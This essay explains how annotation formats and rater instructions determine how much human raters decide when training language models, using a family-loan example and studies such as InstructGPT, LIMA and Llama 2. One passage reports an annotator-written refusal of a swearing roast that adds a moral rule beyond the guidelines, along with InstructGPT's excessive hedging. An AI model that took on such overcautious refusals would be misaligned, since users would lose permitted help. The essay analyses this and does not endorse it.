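# How annotation format shapes the discretion of human raters in language model training

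## What do human raters do in language model training, and what is their discretion?

Large language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which developers adjust a model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but continuing a text is different from answering a person. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked GPT-3, the company's pretrained model, for a short story in French about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more writing assignments. A pretrained model also tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful and biased speech, as Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

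Developers close much of this gap with further training on the work of raters. They pay raters, often through an outside vendor, to write or judge text for training. Research papers also call raters annotators or labelers. How much raters decide for themselves depends partly on the kind of task, called the annotation format, and partly on the instructions for it.

### The three training stages

The classic training sequence is the one Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors received prompts, which are requests of the sort a user might type, and wrote the answers the model ought to give, called demonstrations. OpenAI assembled about 13,000 prompts for this stage, some of them also written by the contractors, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations by making every word of them more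 probable.

In the next stage, reward modelling, a contractor ranked between four and nine model-generated answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields up to 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a separate model, the reward model, which gives a single score to any answer, including answers nobody has read. The score is higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer.

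Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's score to train the language model. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned model it started as. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The contractors' views of good answers enter this stage only through the reward model's rough estimate of them. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose judgments had not been used in training, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. Even so, labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

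The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter method, known as DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The rater's task is the same under both methods, to choose one answer over another.

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists them alongside automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and coding, use software to compare an answer with a known solution. Rubrics are lists of criteria that a model applies to each answer, and the results are combined into one score. With an automatic check, no rater judges the answer, but someone must still decide what to reward besides correctness, and how much.

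### The annotation formats

A request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet can introduce all the formats. The prompt comes from MultiPref, a set of 10,000 answer pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied in *Diverging Preferences* to find out why raters disagree.

A rater who writes a *demonstration* composes the whole answer, and so decides whether to list methods at all. In an *edit*, the rater changes what seems wrong with a draft. In a *pairwise comparison*, the rater reads two finished answers and picks the better one. One answer in the MultiPref pair rejected physical discipline and the other began to list methods, and a rater who would have liked a third approach had no way to ask for it. In a *ranking*, the rater orders more than two answers from best to worst. On a *rating scale*, the rater scores one answer at a time, from 1 to 7 at OpenAI.

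In *rule judgments*, the rater decides only whether an answer breaks a stated rule. Coyne cites raters at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who had to say whether a model had made threatening statements or offered financial advice. In *rubric writing*, the rater drafts the weighted criteria that another person or a model will use to grade answers, so the rater makes the decision about the pet before any answer exists. In *red-teaming*, the rater writes prompts meant to make the model produce something harmful or unwanted, so that the developer can record or correct the failure.

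*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, also describes written criticism and separate scores for qualities such as fluency and relevance. These formats can be combined. OpenAI's contractors used three in one sitting. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked yes or no for problems such as violent content or harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings.

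### Error, rule-following and discretion

When a rater clicks on answer A, the click alone does not show whether the rater decided anything, because three different situations can produce it.

The rater may have made a mistake. HelpSteer2, the other dataset in Zhang and colleagues' study, includes a question about finding a generator of a mathematical group. One answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers. A rater who preferred that answer because it sounded confident would presumably change their mind on learning what the sieve does.

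The rater may also have followed an instruction that settles the case. OpenAI told its labelers that a good answer to a question asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail refutes the premise, and that an answer calling the matter unclear is misleading. A labeler who marks down the vague answer is applying OpenAI's decision. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter rule, used in evaluation rather than training. Its annotators had to put correctness first, and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties.

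Raters exercise discretion when no instruction settles a case. In OpenAI's guidance for its final evaluations, labelers were to rank truthful and harmless answers above helpful ones in most cases, but to favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. OpenAI left it to the labelers' best judgment to decide what counted as "much" more helpful, or whether a list of mild punishments for a dog was only slightly harmful.

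*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses "discretion" in a similar way. It borrows the concept from legal theory and defines it as the latitude annotators have in putting principles into practice. Under this definition, annotators have discretion when principles conflict or when none favours either answer, but not when every relevant principle favours the same one. The paper calls a choice against such a consensus arbitrary. In the harmlessness part of a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, it classed 28.9% of human choices in consensus cases as arbitrary.

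That figure should not be read as an error rate, because the crowdworkers were not given the 21 principles. The principles came from a separate project, and Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply them afterwards. Anthropic had mostly let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Some of the 28.9% will be slips, but a worker who went against the principles by following their own interpretation was exercising discretion in the sense used here.

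Detailed instructions can reduce raters' discretion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on labelling hate speech, a simpler task than judging a chatbot's answers. Sixty people, divided into three groups, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. Those asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average. Agreement was 72.5% among those given a short definition of hate speech and 93.7% among those given detailed guidelines. Giving raters a criterion therefore does little unless someone also works out how it applies, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that even long guidelines have gaps where raters must use their own judgment.

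Where instructions do settle a case, the label reflects the values of whoever wrote them. OpenAI told its labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A labeler comparing the same two answers could therefore have correctly made opposite choices in the two phases. The researchers also told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or honesty about uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors that might matter, although the pumpkin would most likely explode.

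Many instructions don't even make clear whose standard the rater should apply. Coyne observes that a labeler told to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless could reasonably apply company policy, their own convictions or the standards of the community. Different raters will choose different standards, often without noticing that they have a choice.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these cases real training data falls into. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert says that laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private; OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT were among the first to become public. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them after 2022. The InstructGPT documents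 are old for the field but remain unusually informative.

### Values, taste and skill

Discretion is room to decide, and a rater may use values or taste to do so. Values here are views about what the user or other people are owed in an answer, such as whether the model should refuse, warn, take sides or tell someone an unwelcome truth. The pet question calls for this kind of judgment. MultiPref also includes a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky", and a preference between two such recipes is mostly a matter of taste.

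Skill is distinct from discretion. Recognizing that the sieve answer is wrong takes knowledge, and a rater can be right or wrong about it, so how often raters err depends on their skill. Skill also limits how raters can use the discretion they have. Lambert points out that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. A rater with firm views on medical advice but no medical training can express those views more easily in a comparison than in a demonstration.

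In ordinary comparison data, taste seems to account for much of the visible disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and they coded a sample of these cases by hand, allowing several causes for each. Length or level of detail played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Disagreements over two differently worded refusals, where values are more likely to be at stake, made up 20% of the MultiPref sample and did not occur in the HelpSteer2 sample. A value that all the raters share would not appear in these counts, even if it shaped every label in the dataset, because it causes no disagreement.

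Taste and values are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. In one MultiPref pair, two responses answer a question about gold and silver necklaces, one in 356 words and the other in 53. Most people who prefer the short answer probably just like short answers. Someone else may judge length by their values, believing that an assistant should not waste a person's time, or that it should not leave out considerations the person might need.

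Raters sometimes have no settled preference to guide their choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they hold no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. They add that raters may attach different meanings to the same word, so that "helpful" means informative to one, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Such raters can disagree even though each is consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would rather receive or called the two about the same. When ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, their direction of preference matched in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that every free choice reflects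 a firm preference.

A value expressed in a preferred answer may not be the rater's reason for preferring it. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers labelled the human values in 6,501 preferences from Anthropic's dataset and agreed well with one another. Their labels describe the text that the raters chose, but not the raters' reasons. A rater may have picked an answer that expresses compassion because it was clearer than the alternative.

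How much a format lets a rater decide, how much of that decision concerns values, and how much of it survives in the trained model can therefore vary independently. A rater who writes a response from scratch can decide almost everything but may use that freedom on phrasing, while a rater who gives a yes-or-no verdict on a rule has little to decide, but may be deciding a moral question. Which formats let raters' values influence the model most? And since developers choose the formats, how did the mix they use change between 2022 and 2025, and how has it changed since?

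## How can the latitude of one format be compared with that of another?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother who has not repaid earlier loans. One rater writes the answer the model should give, and another picks the better of two answers written by a model. The first rater has more latitude, and splitting latitude into three components helps show how much more. The format determines which responses the rater can give. The instructions tell the rater which criterion to apply, and that criterion may exclude the rater's own opinion about lending to relatives. Finally, the developer may check the rater's response and overrule it.

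### Possible responses

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes that the many ways people can teach a robot what they want can all be described as choices from a set of options, called the choice set. A person who compares two routes chooses from a set of two, while a person who demonstrates a route chooses from every route they could have taken. Switching the robot off is also a choice, because the person could have let it carry on.

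The account also needs a grounding function, which translates each option into behaviour. A demonstrated route is already behaviour, but the instruction "Do not go over the water" must be translated, and a simple translation is the set of all routes that stay dry. For a language model, the behaviour is an answer. Comparisons and demonstrations consist of answers, so they need no translation, but a score of 5 out of 7 does not specify what the model should have written instead.

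Jeon and colleagues then assume that people tend to choose the option whose behaviour they value most, with some errors:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here *C* is the choice set, *c* is the option the person chose, ψ is the grounding function, and *r* is the reward, a number for how good the behaviour is by the person's standards. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is 0, they choose at random. If one of two options is better by one point of reward, they pick it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. For two options, the formula is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Buyl and colleagues note, researchers commonly assume when they train reward models on comparisons.

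The sum in the denominator runs over the whole choice set, so a choice gives information only about how the chosen option differs from the others. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot can infer that walking on the rug is bad, but it learns nothing about the goal. The robot can infer more from a demonstration of the same route, because the person could also have shown a route that missed the goal, or one that grazed the rug and dirtied it. Similarly, in the loan example, if both candidate answers advise the user not to lend, the rater's choice between them cannot reveal whether the rater thinks people should help their brothers.

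Demonstrations have a corresponding weakness. A comparison shows both options on the screen, but a demonstration leaves the choice set implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that whoever interprets the choice may get the set wrong. If a rater writes "don't lend him any more", a literal reading is that the rater prefers that answer to every other possible answer, including one that offers to help the brother make a budget, which the rater may not have thought of.

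The formula also represents each person's choices with a single reward function, and β accounts for whatever does not fit. A developer who fits one reward function to the pooled choices of many raters will therefore treat differences in their values as if they were unreliability. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) extend the account to include features of the person and the interface, such as what the person knows and how tired they are. They also call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback.

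### Counting the options

The number of options limits how much information a single response can convey. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among *N* options conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, and reaches that maximum only if all the options were equally likely beforehand.

A pairwise comparison conveys at most 1 bit, and a score from 1 to 7 at most 2.8. Four answers can be ranked in 24 orders, so ranking them conveys at most 4.6 bits. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, which raises the maximum to 18.5 bits. Ranking nine answers implies 36 pairwise comparisons but conveys fewer than 36 bits, because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already settled the order of A and C.

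When a rater writes an answer, the options are sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and produces. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each freely chosen token conveys 15.6 bits, so an answer of 200 tokens could convey about 3,100 bits. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other formats and to the question about the brother.

| Format | Possible responses | Upper bound | What the rater settles about the loan |
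|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Either of two answers | 1 bit | Which of two finished pieces of advice is better |
| Rule judgment | Yes or no | 1 bit per rule | Whether an answer breaks, say, a rule against financial advice |
| Rating scale | 1 to 7 | 2.8 bits | How good one piece of advice is |
| Ranking of four | 24 orders | 4.6 bits | The order of four pieces of advice |
| Ranking of nine | 362,880 orders | 18.5 bits | The order of nine pieces of advice |
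| Demonstration | Any 200 tokens | About 3,100 bits | Whether to advise at all, what to advise, in what tone and with which warnings |
| Edit | Any change to a draft | As for a demonstration, if the rater may replace everything | Which parts of the draft's advice to keep |
| Rubric writing | Any criteria and weights | 15.6 bits per token, plus the weights | What every good answer to the question must contain, and what matters most |
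| Red-teaming | Any prompt | 15.6 bits per token | Which version of the question to try, such as one in which the brother asks for a message that will make the user feel guilty |

The figure for demonstrations is much too high as a measure of latitude. Almost all sequences of 200 tokens are gibberish that no rater would submit. If only four tokens made sense at each point, the bound would fall from about 3,100 bits to 400. Many of the remaining sequences are paraphrases of one another. "I wouldn't lend him more" and "I would not give him another loan" count as different sequences but give the same advice about the brother. Raters are also limited to the answers they can think of and have the time and skill to write.

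The one-bit bound for a comparison is closer to the truth, since a rater can consider both answers, but it can still be too high. For example, if one answer breaks off mid-sentence, almost every rater will choose the other, and the choice will convey almost no information.

Bits also don't measure how much of a decision concerns values. When a rater compares two answers about lending money to a relative, the choice provides one bit whether the answers disagree about making the loan, which raises the question of what people owe their relatives, or give the same advice and differ only in their use of bullet points. A demonstration may contain only one decision about values, whether to recommend the loan, while the rest of its thousands of bits determine the wording.

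In a ranking or comparison, the values that a rater can express also depend on what the model produced. Suppose it generates four answers about the brother. One tells the user to refuse until the brother has repaid his debts, another suggests lending only what the user can afford to lose, a third says that family should help family, and the last lists some questions to consider without giving advice. Ranking these lets the rater express a good deal about duty, prudence and the proper role of a chatbot. If the model instead generates four versions of the first answer, the ranking can carry just as many bits, but the rater has hardly any chance to use them to express values. In both cases, a rater who thinks the user should offer practical help instead of money can express this only by writing or editing an answer.

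A model does not always learn more from a larger choice set, either. Jeon and colleagues tested a robot that could request whichever type of feedback it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. In their simulated environments, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning its estimate. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, on ten control tasks such as making simulated robots walk. Descriptive feedback, which assigns a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions, generally gave the best results, although demonstrations were best on one swimming task. A program with access to the true reward generated all the feedback, so the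 experiment is evidence of how well models learn from each type, but not of how people would use it. Still, the results make it hard to rank formats by influence according to their number of options.

When people are free to choose how to give feedback, the type they choose is also informative. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has decided against correcting it. Raters who are assigned comparisons do not have this choice, because the developer has already made it for them. A rater who finds both answers useless can say so only if the form includes that option.

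### The criterion

In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, every participant had the same two choices, hateful or not hateful, but the criterion for choosing varied. One group answered according to their personal feelings, which the researchers call descriptive annotation because it invites people to use their own judgment. Another group received detailed guidelines and did prescriptive annotation, which asks people to apply one belief that the guidelines set out.

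Percentage agreement understates the effect of the guidelines, because people who give most posts the same label will often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.78 in the prescriptive group, 0.20 in the descriptive group and 0.15 in the control group, which had only a short definition. There was also no systematic difference between the posts that divided the control group and those that divided the descriptive group. Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that people with few instructions fall back on their own views, even when the question appears to ask for something else.

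The guidelines had this effect without any change of format. The experiment cannot show that the guidelines were right, since raters can agree perfectly in applying a bad definition. In the loan case, raters asked which answer they would rather receive will draw on their own experience of family and money. If the guidelines instead require them to prefer whichever answer leaves the decision to the user, a rater who would never lend to the brother and one who always would should both choose the list of questions.

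No guideline settles every case, however. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, that even a clearly stated principle can leave open which facts matter and how much weight it has against other principles. When the stated principles do not determine a label, someone's judgment has to, though not necessarily the rater's. That judgment can enter through the instructions, a rule for breaking ties, the method of combining several raters' answers or a later stage of training. Razeghi adds that a dataset may appear to follow its principles even though nobody can recover these judgments from the labels.

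Developers who write more principles, or narrower ones, to reduce the rater's discretion face a trade-off. Adding principles makes it more likely that at least one applies, but also that two conflict. In the two datasets that Buyl and colleagues examined, at least two of their 21 principles favoured different answers in 15–20% of pairs. Narrower principles conflict less often but leave more cases uncovered. For example, "respect the user's choices" and "protect the user from harm" may well conflict over the loan. Replacing them with a precise rule about interest rates would remove that conflict, but the rater would then have no guidance about the brother.

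Buyl and colleagues call a rater's discretion meaningful when principles conflict, because the choice shows which principle the rater puts first. They call it unconstrained when no principle applies, because the choice could then have any explanation or none. Adding instructions can therefore change what raters use their discretion for without reducing how often they have it.

### Extension, evidence and authority

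The criterion also depends on why the developer is asking raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgment can play. Under the extension model, raters try to answer as the designers would if they had the time. Under the evidence model, they supply information the designers lack, about facts or about what a community believes. Under the authority model, their decision counts because they are a representative group of the people the system will affect.

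Each of the three roles calls for different wording. "Which best fits company policy?" treats the rater as an extension of the company. "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" treats the rater as a source of evidence about a fact, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" as a source of evidence about other people's views. Raters are given authority when they are asked what the system ought to be able to produce, or asked to weigh helpfulness against harmfulness "as a representative of the community". Other wordings, such as "Evaluate whether this output is offensive", fit all three roles, so the rater has to guess which one is meant.

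A rater comparing two answers about the brother could be asked any of these questions, and the choice set would be the same each time. But a rater who privately favours helping family should set that opinion aside when asked about company policy. They should also set it aside when asked what most people think, unless their view happens to be typical. Their own opinion should decide the matter only when the question gives them that authority.

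The role Coyne prefers for raters depends on the subject. If there is an independent standard, such as the correct dose of a medicine, raters should normally provide evidence. If reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question, the evidence model does not fit, and the developer has to choose between extension and authority. The loan question contains both kinds of issue. A lawyer would be a good rater for the factual issue of whether a written agreement would be legally enforceable, but whether to risk money on an unreliable brother is not a matter of fact. Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own instructions, raters and checks, instead of asking for one overall verdict, as many developers do.

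These wordings are based mainly on argument. Survey research has shown that small changes to a question can substantially alter people's answers, but Coyne says researchers still need to test how instructions affect the raters who train language models. Judging by Röttger and colleagues' control group, a developer who wants raters to extend company policy will have to explain the policy as well as mention it.

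### Checks

Even if the rater has judged the two answers about the brother in good faith, whether the judgment counts may depend on someone else. A developer can reject raters before they start, compare their work with labels written by its own staff, combine several raters' answers into one, or discard or even reverse individual labels.

OpenAI and Anthropic both trained models on human preferences between answers in 2022, but they checked their raters differently. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences". Coyne reports that they tested how well applicants agreed with them, with a flexible cut-off at 75%, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic chose its workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was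 very poor. Coyne classes OpenAI's project as extension and Anthropic's as evidence. A worker with unusual views about family loans could keep expressing them at Anthropic, while OpenAI might never have hired an applicant who regularly disagreed with its researchers.

Neither company followed one model consistently. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups, which makes more sense if the applicants were meant to supply knowledge the researchers lacked. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which mixed its judgment with theirs. Coyne objects to some combinations of models. For example, a company that claims its raters represent the public, but removes those who disagree with its staff, keeps control over the results while appearing to share responsibility for them.

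Combining labels is a less visible way of overruling raters. If three of five raters prefer the answer that tells the user to refuse the loan, a majority vote records a preference for refusal and omits the other two raters' preference. The developer could instead record that 60% preferred that answer. Coyne thinks a single verdict is usually adequate when raters stand in for the designers, because disagreement is then mostly noise. When the aim is to learn what a community thinks, the split is part of the finding, and a single verdict omits it.

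Reviewers can rarely check such decisions afterwards. Buyl and colleagues compare raters with judges, who must also apply general principles to unforeseen cases. However, judges' decisions build up slowly as precedents and other courts can correct them, while a rater's choice can affect millions of conversations soon after the model is released. Raters also do not usually give reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators seldom record which guideline they relied on, so the connection between guideline and label is lost. The paper proposes that they report the relevant guidelines with each label, so that a reviewer could tell whether a rater chose the list of questions about the loan because of a rule on financial advice or because they disliked the alternatives.

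In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of giving raters more guidance and better means of checking, again with the format held fixed. Their team at Skywork AI was building reward models from public preference data. In one experiment, the same annotators judged pairs of answers under three protocols, using a different subset of the data for each. Under the simplest, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. Under the second, they also saw notes generated by a language model, which described the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, what a good answer should offer and how to judge that particular pair. Under the full protocol, they also had to follow detailed verification rules, such as using a search engine to check facts and having a language model run any code, but they still made the final judgment.

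The team's initial reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Adding data curated under the simplest protocol raised the score by 0.4 points, adding the notes raised it by 1.1, and the full protocol raised it by 3.2. To check that the subsets were comparable, the team had first trained a reward model on each, and the scores were within 0.6 points of one another. The 0.4-point gain is smaller than that difference and may mean little. The 3.2-point gain is much too large to be explained by differences between the subsets, though the experiment covered only one round of a longer process.

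Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the reward models, not the discretion of the annotators. The notes and rules restricted discretion by specifying what to look for, while the search engine and code tests improved skill by helping annotators avoid mistakes. The results do not show how much each contributed. For the question about the brother, a search might establish whether an informal loan is enforceable, but the annotator would still need the guideline, or an opinion, to decide whether the user should make one.

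In the same project, Liu and colleagues also reversed earlier labels on a large scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. From the remaining 14 million, they took pairs in which their process favoured the answer originally marked as worse, and swapped the labels. An experimental reward model averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks when its training data included these pairs and 85.8 when it did not. Models had produced many of the original labels, but some of the public data came from people, so a rater's preference could enter training reversed.

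### How much format settles

Format limits how much discretion raters can have, and instructions cannot raise that limit. Raters who compare two answers about the brother can favour one but cannot suggest a third, even if the developer invites them to follow their conscience. Within that limit, discretion depends much less on format. Guidelines made the hate speech raters' judgements far more uniform without changing their two options, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave their raters different amounts of independence in much the same task.

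Format affects latitude indirectly, because some responses are easier to check than others. A developer can count automatically how often a rater's comparisons match those of its staff. But two good raters will almost never write the same answer, so somebody has to read a demonstration to evaluate it, as OpenAI's researchers did when they scored applicants' sample answers. Writers may therefore keep more latitude because their work is harder to supervise, though a strict enough brief can still remove it. A rater told to advise against the loan, in a sympathetic tone and under 100 words, chooses the wording but decides almost nothing about the brother. By contrast, a rater asked only to click on the answer they would want from a friend may be deciding the whole moral question.

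## How much does a rater decide when writing an example answer?

A rater who writes an answer to the question about the brother from scratch decides everything in it, including what to advise, how certain to sound, and when to stop. The rater makes some of these choices deliberately and others out of habit. The developer then trains the model to reproduce the answer token by token, and the training method cannot distinguish the choices the rater cared about from the rest.

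### What the model learns from a written answer

Supervised fine-tuning works by reducing a number called the loss. For a prompt *x* and a written answer *y* of *T* tokens, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and each term in the sum concerns one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the rater wrote "no" where the model gave "no" a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 90%, it adds only 0.1. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that they set the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero, so Meta's chat model learned from the answers alone.

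Every token in the answer has its own term in the formula, and all the terms are weighted equally, so a hedge such as "probably" counts in the same way as the recommendation it qualifies. The terms differ only in size. A token that already had a high probability adds almost nothing, so training changes the model most where the rater wrote something the model was unlikely to produce.

Omissions also affect training, although no term in the training objective represents them. The probabilities of all the possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If the rater finishes without suggesting a written loan agreement, and the training text marks where the answer ends, the model becomes more likely to stop at that point and less likely to add a sentence about written agreements.

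Two raters might write these answers about the brother:

> I wouldn't lend it. He hasn't repaid the earlier loans, so he probably won't repay this one, and being his sibling doesn't oblige you to keep lending. You could tell him kindly that you can't lend more until he has settled what he owes.

> I would help him if you can afford it. He hasn't repaid the earlier loans, so he probably won't repay this one, but family should look after each other. I would tell him kindly that this is a gift and you don't expect it back.

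The writers agree about the facts, including the forecast, but disagree about what siblings owe each other. Fine-tuning on the first answer makes the model more likely to write "wouldn't" after "I", and then to remark on the limits of obligation. Fine-tuning on the second makes it more likely to offer help and remark on family duty. Because the model predicts each token from the ones before it, the opening words largely determine the moral position that the rest of the answer takes.

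Either answer also teaches things its writer may never have thought of as decisions. Both recommend a course of action without first asking why the brother needs the money, and neither mentions any help other than cash. It is harder to tell how far the lesson extends, because a single example is consistent with more than one interpretation. The first answer could teach a model to be wary of unreliable borrowers, or to put the user's interests before those of relatives in general.

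If the training data contain both answers, the model should in theory learn to give each as often as the writers did. Suppose 60% of writers advise against the loan and 40% recommend it. If *p* is the model's probability of advising against it, the average loss on that decision is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* is 0.6. Two users who ask the same question may therefore get opposite advice. A reward model trained on the same people's comparisons would tend to score the majority's answer higher, and reinforcement learning would push the language model towards it.

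Real models do not match their writers this closely. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the InstructGPT demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not been trained on, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving. The higher ratings therefore did not come from better predicting how another contractor would have worded the answer.

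### What developers asked of their writers

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) told the contractors who wrote example answers to work out what the user wanted as best they could, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness, as it did throughout its training data. The contractors could not see where their answers would be read, so one who received the question about the brother would know that the user wanted advice, but not whether the user could afford to lose the money.

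OpenAI screened the contractors who wrote example answers. It tested whether applicants agreed with its researchers and had them answer a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6, but made the final selection subjectively. Nineteen of the contractors later answered a voluntary survey, and all of them agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Of those who answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. People who find the same instructions equally clear could still have grown up with different values, such as different ideas about what they owe a brother.

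Touvron and colleagues at Meta reversed OpenAI's priorities. They asked annotators for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and told them to put harmlessness above helpfulness wherever a prompt might lead to a problematic answer. The annotators also wrote the prompts. One wrote a request for a brutal roast with swearing, then refused it, saying that vulgar language and deliberately hurting someone's feelings are never acceptable.

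Meta's guidelines explain only part of that refusal. They ruled out offensive and abusive content, which excluded the roast as requested, but they might well have allowed a gentler one without the swearing. The annotator chose to refuse outright and to add a moral principle that few people who enjoy being roasted would accept. OpenAI's researchers put helpfulness first and allowed their model to comply with potentially harmful requests, so a contractor there would have had good reason to write the roast.

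Touvron and colleagues at Meta came to doubt the value of written answers. They observed that even proficient annotators write very differently from one another, and that the model learns this variety, including the badly executed answers. They added that the best annotators' writing limits how well the model can perform, and that people are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two answers than when they write one.

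The last point is plausible, but the paper does not directly compare raters who write answers with raters who compare them, and raters with only two options will often agree by chance. Even when comparing answers, OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The complaint about variety is also mainly about quality. But the two answers about the brother give very different advice, and neither is badly written.

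Meta's researchers closely examined 180 examples and found, to their surprise, that the fine-tuned model's own answers were often as good as those written by people. They stopped after collecting 27,540 written examples and moved more of the work to comparisons. They also found that examples from different vendors, the companies that recruited the writers, could produce markedly different models.

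### How few writers can set a model's manner

If a model imitates the people who write its examples, it matters how many people are needed to write them. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The paper has 15 authors, so at most 15 people wrote those answers, and they were researchers rather than hired raters.

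The researchers who built the LIMA dataset wanted its answers to share a single voice. Many of the answers they wrote acknowledge the question before responding to it. They also selected borrowed material to fit, for instance by discarding Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and picking the Reddit stories by hand. Their own answers made up a fifth of the examples. Going by the average lengths they report, though, those answers were only about a tenth of the answer text, while wikiHow articles supplied more than half. Much of their influence therefore came from deciding which answers by other people sounded like a helpful assistant.

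The resulting chatbot was surprisingly good for its time. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts, and rated them as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding only 30 conversations to the training data, ten of which the researchers composed, raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. In tests on a smaller model, better example answers and more varied prompts improved the results, but using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not.

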